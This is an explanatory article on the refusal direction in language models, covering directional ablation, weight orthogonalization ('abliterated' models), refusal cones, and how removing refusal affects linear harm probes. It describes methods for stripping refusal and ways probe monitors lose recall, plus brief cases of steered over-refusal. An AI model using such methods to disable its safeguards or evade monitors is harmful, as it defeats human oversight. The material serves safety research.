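# The refusal direction in language models, and whether removing it also disables harm probes

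## What are a refusal direction and a harm probe?

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction, called the refusal direction, in the model's internal activations. These are the numbers the model computes between receiving a request and replying. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Erasing it made a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

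A harm probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that uses the same activations to score how harmful a request or reply is. Some companies use probes as a safeguard alongside refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in Gemini. Since refusal and the probe both depend on the model's activations, a change that removes refusal might also disable the probe.

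### The residual stream and the chat template

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers, one layer after another. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes the token itself. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because the stream itself does no processing, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

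The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives 4,096 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 5,120 for two larger Qwen models. These sizes are typical of the models researchers use to study refusal. Below, "activation" means the value of this vector at one layer and one token.

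Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the fifth token of a request therefore contains no information from the sixth, and only vectors at or after the last token can reflect the whole request.

Before the model receives the user's words, software wraps them in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and, in many models, where the reply should start. The patterns differ between models. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows two chat models built from the same base model that use quite different markers.

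Two positions in the wrapped text matter here. The instruction position is the last token of the request, such as the question mark in "How can I kill a Python process?", by which point the model has read the entire request. The template's closing tokens follow, and the last of them, just before the reply, is the template position. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that these closing tokens are identical for every request, so any difference between two prompts at the template position must come from the text before it. The model also computes the first token of its reply from the vector at this position after the last layer, so a decision to refuse has to be present in that vector.

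### Concepts as directions

Two numbers define a point on a plane, and the arrow from the origin to that point has a length and a direction. In the same way, a list of 4,096 numbers defines an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A common hypothesis is that models represent concepts such as truth, sentiment or the language of a text as directions in this space. Single entries in the list are a poor place to look for these concepts because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole space together with the matrices that read from it and write to it would not change the model's behavior.

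The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference in means, which is the average activation over prompts that have some property minus the average over prompts that lack it. Suppose an invented model has activations of only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (5, 4) and (3, 2), which average to (4, 3). Two harmless prompts give (2, 0) and (0, −2), which average to (1, −1). The difference in means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one in the same direction.

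Projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. To calculate it, we multiply their matching numbers and add the products, so the projection of (5, 4) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1; (3, 4) and (4, 3), which are about 16 degrees apart, have 0.96; and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have 0. Unlike in two dimensions, two random directions among vectors of 4,096 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically around 0.016 or −0.016, so a value of 0.3 indicates a strong relation.

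To find a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the mean activation on the harmless ones from the mean on the harmful ones. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and each template token after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

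### A linear harm probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm, and it may then block the request or pass it to a slower and more careful check. In the invented model, w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2.3 put zero halfway between the two groups' averages:

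| Prompt | Activation | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Harmful, second | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Harmless, first | (2, 0) | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Harmless, second | (0, −2) | −1.6 | −3.9 |

With the threshold at zero, this probe makes no mistakes. Tsatsos points out that only the component of x along w affects the score. Moving the first harmful activation from (5, 4) to (9, 1) is a large change, but it is perpendicular to w, so the score stays at 3.9.

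Real probes usually get their weights from logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores match a set of labelled examples as closely as possible. A few hundred examples can be enough. Designers also choose which layer the probe reads and how it handles the tokens. Some probes read a single position. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that average over all the tokens, and non-linear probes that apply a small neural network before the final sum.

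Probes are attractive mainly because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which has to compute its activations anyway. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with a second, smaller language model raises running costs by about a quarter. Their better linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model it guards.

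### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Two rates describe a probe at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. A threshold and its two rates together are called an operating point.

In practice, people tend to choose the threshold by first deciding how many false alarms to accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) run a detector on harmless prompts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed, or 5% in a looser setting. Even at 1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day. The rate also holds only while real traffic resembles the prompts used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold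 to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a tidy collection of written instructions, the probe flagged between 12% and 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates two classes without requiring a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from a machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For a harm probe, that is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The probe's AUROC on the four invented prompts is 1.0, because both harmful prompts score above both harmless ones.

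A probe can have a high AUROC but very poor recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless prompts, 20 score above every harmful prompt and the other 980 score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.98. A 1% false-positive limit allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must be above some of those 20 scores, and therefore above every harmful prompt, which makes recall zero. If the limit is raised to 2%, recall can reach 100%.

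Real detectors can come close to this. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2, an older chat model from Meta, caught 11% of the prompts in one family of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Their linear probe on the same model had a mean AUROC of 0.950 over twelve such families. Its mean recall was 70.5% when the false-positive rate was capped at 5%, and 36.3% when it was capped at 1%.

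Probes score better on plainly worded requests, but their recall at a strict threshold is still well below their AUROC. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions in 12 small models and reached an average AUROC of 0.982, with recall of 79.7% at a 1% false-positive rate. A safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same test prompts, but its recall was only 30%. So an unchanged AUROC after someone removes a model's refusal would be weak evidence that a probe still works as a safeguard, because its recall at a strict threshold could have fallen a long way.

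### Three ways to switch refusal off

One method, directional ablation, edits the activations while the model runs. It computes each activation's component along the refusal direction and subtracts it. In the invented model, (5, 4) has a component of 6.2 along (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting that leaves (1.28, −0.96), whose projection on the direction is zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, so that later layers never received the component.

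Another method edits the weights, the model's stored parameters. Weight orthogonalization alters each matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has no component along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically equivalent to ablating at run time, but it produces an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run. People have released many such files as "abliterated" models, and researchers now use them as test cases. A narrower edit may leave some refusal behind. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing one direction from the output matrices of a single layer reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests to zero in an OLMo and a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. Further training on harmful examples can also undo refusal by changing the weights, but it doesn't target a chosen direction,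 and the activations may shift in many directions at once.

A prompt can have a similar effect without access to the model's internals. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that a small Qwen chat model refused and appended a string optimized to defeat refusal. At the last token, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless requests, but it stayed high when they appended a random string of the same length. They examined only one model and one optimized string, so other jailbreaks may work differently. Unlike the two edits, a prompt changes the model's input, so its effects on what a probe reads may extend beyond the refusal direction.

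### Why one change might disable both safeguards

Whatever disables refusal might also disable a harm probe, because the probe depends on the chat model's internals. A separate classifier that reads the text of a request has its own weights, so editing the chat model can't change how it classifies that text. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might hold up worse than other classifiers, partly because they are "integrated into the model being attacked", though they had not tested their probes against attacks aimed directly at them.

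Researchers also build the two objects from similar data and with similar methods, which adds to the worry. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and three similar sources, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, and Tehabsim and colleagues included both in the training data for their linear probe. Llorente-Saguer remarks that "the same arithmetic" lies behind the refusal direction and a difference-in-means harm direction. The two differ in which tokens the activations come from and in the test a direction has to pass. A refusal direction must change the model's behaviour, whereas a harm direction only has to sort held-out prompts correctly.

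The labels also overlap, because a well-trained chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in these collections and answers nearly all the harmless ones. A classifier fitted to them could therefore have learned to detect either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the direction they had named for refusal might represent "harm" or "danger". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that other researchers often assumed the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, and that some interpreted removing it as making the model treat the input as harmless. If that were right, removing the direction would leave little for a harm probe to detect.

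Mishra and colleagues make the alternatives testable by treating a harm score as a mixture of a judgment of the request and the model's plan to refuse it. A score that mostly reflects the plan will fall whenever refusal becomes less likely, and it cannot catch a request the model is fully willing to answer, which is the case a second safeguard is meant to catch. A score based on the judgment could survive, provided the judgment remains in the activations and the probe's weights are not too close to the removed direction.

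## Is refusal controlled by one direction or by several?

How much removing refusal impairs a harm probe depends partly on how many directions control refusal. If there is only one, removing it takes one dimension out of an activation with thousands. If there are several, a thorough removal takes out more dimensions, and any of them might lie close to the direction of the probe's weights.

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that one direction is enough to control refusal. Later studies confirmed that removing one direction usually stops most refusals, but they also found many other directions that control refusal.

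### How Arditi and colleagues chose a direction

The 13 models have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Some developers taught refusal by fine-tuning and others by preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between replies. The result therefore doesn't depend on one training method.

There is one candidate direction for each layer and each template token after the request, so Llama-3 8B, with 32 layers and five such tokens, has 160 candidates. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests to measure how likely the model was to begin its reply with a refusal when they removed or added each candidate. They could estimate this from the first token because refusals nearly always open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". They rejected any candidate whose removal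 changed the model's predictions on harmless requests by more than a set limit.

The search for a refusal direction excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that late in the network may encode little more than the word "I" at the start of a refusal. Removing it would block the word without changing the decision to refuse. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last template token, just before the reply, and in the other four it came from an earlier template token. The search did not cover the request's own tokens, so it could not have found a direction that is present only while the model reads the request.

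### The mathematics of removing and adding it

Let r be the chosen difference in means and r̂ the same arrow scaled to length one. Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a single number, the projection of x onto r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, and subtracting that part from x leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues do this twice in every layer, because each layer writes to the residual stream in two steps.

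The weight edit has the same form. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, it substitutes

W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

A matrix's output is a weighted sum of its columns. The edit removes the component along r̂ from every column, so the output of W' has no component along r̂ for any input. In the invented model from earlier, where r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the column (5, 0) has a component of 3 along r̂. The edit changes this column to (3.2, −2.4), whose component along r̂ is zero.

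To see why this matches ablation at run time, suppose the stream holds x and W adds Wt, where t is the matrix's input. Ablating the total gives

(x − r̂r̂ᵀx) + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t

If nothing written to the stream so far has a component along r̂, then r̂ᵀx is zero and the total is x + W't, which is what the edited matrix produces. The argument starts at the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's first vector, and then applies to each later write in turn. It holds only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream.

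Addition uses a simpler formula, x' = x + r. Arditi and colleagues add r at its full length, at every token, but only in the layer it came from. Because r is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, adding it moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one.

### What removal and addition did to the models

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. The researchers measured this by searching replies for stock refusal phrases and by running Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that detects harmful text. The second check matters because a reply can be harmless even if it contains no refusal phrase. For example, an edited Llama-3 70B responded to a request for proof that the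 Earth is flat by explaining that the Earth is round.

In the reverse test, adding the direction on 100 everyday requests made the models start refusing those too. Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The removal test shows that refusal normally depends on the direction, and the addition test shows that adding more of it is enough to cause refusal. Neither test rules out other directions that would also pass. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

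Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most other abilities. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on this test fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects models refuse to discuss.

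The edit also worked much less well on some models when they had their usual system prompt, the text that an operator places before a conversation. This table gives the share of 159 harmful requests from another test set, HarmBench, with which edited models complied:

| Edited model | With its default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
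| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama-2's default system prompt instructs the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes it as a helpful assistant. The wording doesn't explain the whole difference, because the edited Qwen 7B and 14B still complied with 75.5% and 78.0% of requests when Arditi and colleagues gave them Llama-2's prompt. The weight edit stops a model from writing along r̂ under any prompt, so the Llama-2 models must have had some other way of avoiding harmful answers, which a system prompt could activate.

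### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3 families. They require a refusal direction to have two properties. The first is monotonic scaling, which means that adding more of the direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. The second is surgical ablation, which means that removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse, while it still behaves normally on harmless ones.

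They searched for vectors with these properties instead of averaging activations. Removing the vectors they found suppressed refusal about as well as removing the difference in means. In Llama-3 8B, the rate of successful harmful answers on JailbreakBench was 2.9% before any edit, 79.7% with the difference in means removed and 80.3% with the new direction removed. Removing the new directions also did less damage elsewhere. Llama-3 8B's TruthfulQA score fell from 52.8 to 48.7 with the difference in means removed, but only to 51.0 with the new direction removed. Across the models, the loss was about 40% smaller on average. Some of the side effects that Arditi and colleagues saw may therefore have come from their choice of direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

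Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call cones. A cone has a few basis vectors b₁, b₂, …, b_N at its edges, each of length one and perpendicular to the others. It contains every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative

apart from the zero vector. With two basis vectors the cone is a quarter of a plane. With three, it is every direction in which one can point into a room from one of its corners. In a refusal cone, all of these directions should have both properties, including the mixtures. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would combine a push toward refusal with a push away from it.

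An invented example shows how two perpendicular directions could each control refusal. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's components along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 5. A harmful request has 3 along each, so the total is 6. The effect of a removal depends on the direction:

| Direction removed | Total left | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Refuses |
| b₁ | 3 | Answers |
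| b₂ | 3 | Answers |
| Halfway between b₁ and b₂ | 0 | Answers |
| b₁ − b₂, outside the cone | 6 | Refuses |

Adding 6 along either b₁ or b₂ also makes this model refuse a harmless request whose total was zero. Both directions therefore pass the removal test and the addition test, even though they are perpendicular.

The same example suggests why removing one basis vector works less reliably as cones gain dimensions. If the total of 6 is spread evenly over five basis vectors, removing one leaves 4.8, barely under the threshold. For a request with a total of 7, removing one of the five leaves 5.6, so the model still refuses. With only two basis vectors, removing one would leave 3.5, which is under the threshold.

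Real models behave in a broadly similar way. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone, removed them one at a time and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but as the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions worked poorly. The basis vectors tend to fail first because they lie at the edges of the cone. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much worse at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this is because their activations have more room for perpendicular directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest. Adding a direction to cause refusal kept working at higher cone dimensions than removing one to prevent it. The invented model has the same asymmetry, since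 adding 6 along any one basis vector crosses the threshold however many basis vectors there are.

A model can have a cone of refusal directions without having several mechanisms for refusing. The invented model has a two-dimensional cone, but it follows one rule about one total. Wollschläger and colleagues do have some evidence for more than one mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, they sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each request. When they took only a few samples, this worked better than the same number of random attempts with a single direction, which suggests that different directions work best on different requests. They also found several directions that passed a stricter test of independence than being perpendicular, although success fell as they looked for more.

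Wollschläger and colleagues fitted every direction to the same target replies, which came from models steered with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions controlling refusal may exist.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The last is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless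 request, often because the request sounds dangerous.

Each direction is a difference in means between 32 requests of one kind and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for two different kinds of request typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because when Joad and colleagues drew fresh samples of the same kind of request, the directions had an average similarity above 0.95. The safety and policy directions formed one cluster, and those for missing abilities or missing information formed another.

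Steering, or adding a direction to make a model refuse more, produced much more uniform results. Joad and colleagues built a test set on which each unmodified model refused exactly half of the requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Accuracy stayed near 50% because mistaken refusals increased about as much as correct ones. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in the other two models, but the two refusal rates were still close, at 65% and 70% in Llama-3 8B and 50% and 47% in Qwen 7B.

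Rates near 100% are weak evidence of a common mechanism on their own, because they leave little room for the directions to differ. The two rates also rose together at lower strengths for all 11 directions, which is stronger evidence.

The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all the refusals they classified cited the limits of an AI system. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% cited an unclear request. With the main safety direction, all of them cited harm, law or ethics. This pattern was weaker in the other two models. In Llama-3 8B, for example, steering with the "person" direction most often produced a refusal on safety grounds.

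Different directions can have the same effect on refusal rates if they share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of two perpendicular arrows of length one: c, which is common to all 11 kinds, and s, which is specific to one kind and perpendicular to every other kind's s. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding any of them moves the activation equally far along c, which could raise refusal by the same amount, while s changes the wording.

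Removal would be less uniform. If an activation c + s₂ comes from a request of the second kind, projecting out the first kind's direction, c + s₁, takes away half of c. The rest might be enough for a refusal. Averaging all 11 directions keeps the shared arrow c at full length, while the specific arrows mostly cancel out. Projecting out the average takes away all of c, whichever kind of request the activation came from.

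Joad and colleagues found roughly this contrast. They took requests that each model had refused and counted how many it stopped refusing after a removal:

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one kind of refusal | 0% to 14.1% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.9% to 73.5% |
| Fitted to a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while refusal rates on incomplete, unanswerable and similar requests stayed at roughly 30% to 50%. This is not easy to reconcile with the comparison above, where the main safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The strong result for the mixed direction is easier to interpret because it appeared in all three models.

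Sparse autoencoders also provide evidence for a shared component. These are separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with the ten features most associated with a kind of refusal again raised correct and mistaken refusals together. Steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

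### Twelve models with the same training

Most of these experiments use one copy of each model, so a result could reflect chance differences in how that copy was trained. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested the direction in twelve models with one billion parameters each. They started from three pretraining runs that used the same data but different random seeds. They repeated post-training, including safety training, four times from each run, changing only the order of the examples.

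Removing a model's own refusal direction at least doubled its compliance with plain harmful requests in all twelve models that Chang and colleagues tested. On average, the share of replies that an automatic judge did not label as refusals rose from 26.4% to 94.1%. As a control, they removed a random direction from three of the models, which changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points. When they took every model's refusal direction from the same layer and template token, the share at least doubled in only ten of the twelve.

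Getting the result in all twelve models required dropping the usual limit on side effects, because no candidate direction met it in five of them. The edited models still wrote coherent replies, but in those five, removing the direction may have changed more than refusal.

In one model, Chang and colleagues also tested directly whether adding more of the direction always increases refusal. They added seven different amounts, from negative to positive, while the model responded to jailbreak prompts. The share of replies not labelled as refusals fell at every step, from 74.1% at the lowest setting to 48.4% with nothing added and 21.4% at the highest.

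Refusal directions from different pretraining runs had cosine similarities close to zero, and removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect. Chang and colleagues then rotated the other run's direction with a map fitted to align the two models' activations on the same text. Removing the rotated direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction. The runs seem to have learned similar structures in different coordinates, so a refusal direction is specific to the model it came from.

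In three models, a rotated direction worked about as well as the chosen one, or better, even though its cosine similarity to the closest of the model's own candidates from the averaging method was only about 0.5. Chang and colleagues point out that removal already brings most models close to the maximum, so a partly aligned direction can reach it too.

### What "single direction" can mean

Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, distinguish how many directions are needed to control a behavior from how many can control it. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control. For refusals that come from safety training, they find that one dimension is enough, and that several distinct directions give comparable control. For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions did not capture all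 the ways steering can change the behavior.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that a larger share of the variation in activations lies along one leading direction for refusals of harmful requests than for over-refusals, in which a model wrongly refuses a harmless request. Over-refusals need substantially more directions to account for 80% of their variation. A direction fitted to harmful requests may therefore miss much of what happens in over-refusals.

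Training may explain why safety refusals are so concentrated. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the refusal direction in a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to training examples in which refusals keep opening with the same words. More varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to remove. The number of directions that matter therefore depends partly on how developers write their training data, and it could change as their methods change. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that whether refusal can be completely removed from newer models depends on the release, the method and how much the edit is allowed to change the model's predictions.

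One direction is often enough to control whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, but other directions, some of them perpendicular to the first, also work. A model's activations also contain other information related to refusal, and much of it can remain even when removing one direction stops the model from refusing.

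## What does removing a direction do to a linear probe?

Removing a direction can affect a harm probe in two ways. It removes the part of the probe's score that came from that direction, a direct effect we can calculate with simple algebra. It also changes the inputs to later layers, which may then write something different to the residual stream. We can measure this indirect effect only by experiment.

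### The direct effect

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w · x + b. Directional ablation replaces x with x − r̂(r̂ · x), so the score becomes

w · x − (w · r̂)(r̂ · x) + b

Removing a direction r̂ from an activation x subtracts (w · r̂)(r̂ · x) from the probe's score. The first factor is the probe's weight on that direction, which is the same for every prompt. The second is the activation's component along the direction, which varies by prompt. If either factor is zero, the score doesn't change.

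Grouping the terms differently gives (w − (w · r̂)r̂) · x + b. Removing r̂ from the activations therefore has the same effect on the score as removing it from the probe's weights instead.

To detect harm, a probe needs a gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts. Let δ be the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. The constant b cancels out, so the gap is w · δ before the removal and

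w · δ − (w · r̂)(r̂ · δ)

afterwards.

If the probe's weights are parallel to r̂, every prompt scores b after ablation, because the rest of the score came from the removed direction. AUROC then drops to 0.5, since it counts a tie as half a success. This would happen in the invented model from earlier, where the refusal direction and the probe's weights were both (0.6, 0.8). After ablation, all four prompts would score −2.3, and a probe with its threshold at zero would never flag a prompt.

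If the probe's weights are perpendicular to r̂, removing r̂ has no direct effect on the probe's output, however large the activations' component along r̂ was. A probe with no special relation to refusal would be close to this case, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the weights have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.016 with r̂, and δ extends 4 units along r̂, the gap would shrink by only 0.064.

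At angles in between, removing the direction usually narrows the probe's gap, but it widens the gap if w · r̂ and r̂ · δ have opposite signs.

The same arithmetic applies when someone removes several perpendicular directions, such as the basis vectors of a refusal cone. A probe that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with one removed direction keeps 95% of its weight vector's length. If it has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each of five removed directions, it keeps 74%.

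The formula also covers probes that average activations over several tokens, because ablating before or after averaging gives the same result. It doesn't cover probes that take the largest value across tokens or apply a small neural network before the final sum.

### A worked example

Suppose r̂ and u are perpendicular directions of length one, and

w = 0.6r̂ + 0.8u

δ = 4r̂ + 3u

Suppose b is zero and harmless activations average zero. Activations are normally distributed around their group's average, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

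Before the removal, the gap is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 because w has length one. A random harmful score minus a random harmless one has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.9997.

Ablation takes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 off the gap and leaves 2.4. It also removes the noise along r̂, so the standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.8. The gap has halved, but measured in standard deviations it has only fallen from 4.8 to 3. AUROC depends on this ratio, so it stays high:

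| | Before removal | After removal, old threshold | After removal, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between average scores | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AUROC | 0.9997 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Threshold | 2.326 | 2.326 | 1.861 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Recall | 99.3% | 54% | 75% |

The old threshold is now just below the average harmful score, so the probe catches little more than half of the harmful prompts. False alarms also become rarer, so an operator who tracked only false alarms might think the probe had improved. Lowering the threshold to 1.861 brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and raises recall to about 75%. The ablation has removed the information needed to get back to 99.3%. Refitting the probe would not help in this example, because the two groups now differ only along u, and the remaining weights already point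 that way.

The example also assumes that harmless activations have no component along r̂ on average. Suppose instead that both groups are shifted 2 units further along r̂. Every score before the removal is then 1.2 higher, so the threshold for 1% false positives is 3.526. The removal takes away the extra 1.2, and recall at the old threshold falls to 8%. If both groups are shifted 2 units the other way, the threshold is 1.126. After the removal, recall is still 94%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 8%. The AUROC after the removal is 0.983 in all of these cases, so it can't be used to tell whether a probe with the old threshold will miss most harmful prompts or raise eight times as many false alarms.

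### When no linear probe can succeed

A refitted probe can use any direction along which harmful and harmless activations still differ. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two groups have the same average activation if and only if no linear probe can beat a constant guess, which gives every prompt the same score.

Beating a constant guess means having a lower average loss, which is a penalty for wrong scores. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimizes. With a convex loss, the average penalty over a group of scores is never lower than the penalty for the group's average score. For example, under squared error with a target of 1, scores of 0 and 2 each have a penalty of 1, while their average, 1, has no penalty.

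A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, the probe gives them the same average score, and its loss is at least as high as it would be if it gave every example that score.

Removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two averages equal because it deletes all of δ. In the worked example, r̂ wasn't parallel to δ, so removing r̂ left a difference of 3u that a probe could use.

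Removing a working probe's weight vector can still leave enough information for a refitted probe to work. In the worked example, removing w would reduce the original probe's AUROC to 0.5, but the class averages would still differ by 1.12r̂ − 0.84u. This difference has length 1.4, so a refitted probe could reach an AUROC of 0.84.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with real models. They trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm in a Llama and a Qwen model, removed each probe's weight vector from the activations it read, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were again highly accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. But the new probes were linear too, so a simpler explanation is that the first weight vectors weren't parallel to the difference in means. That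 is likely, since each probe learned from only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts.

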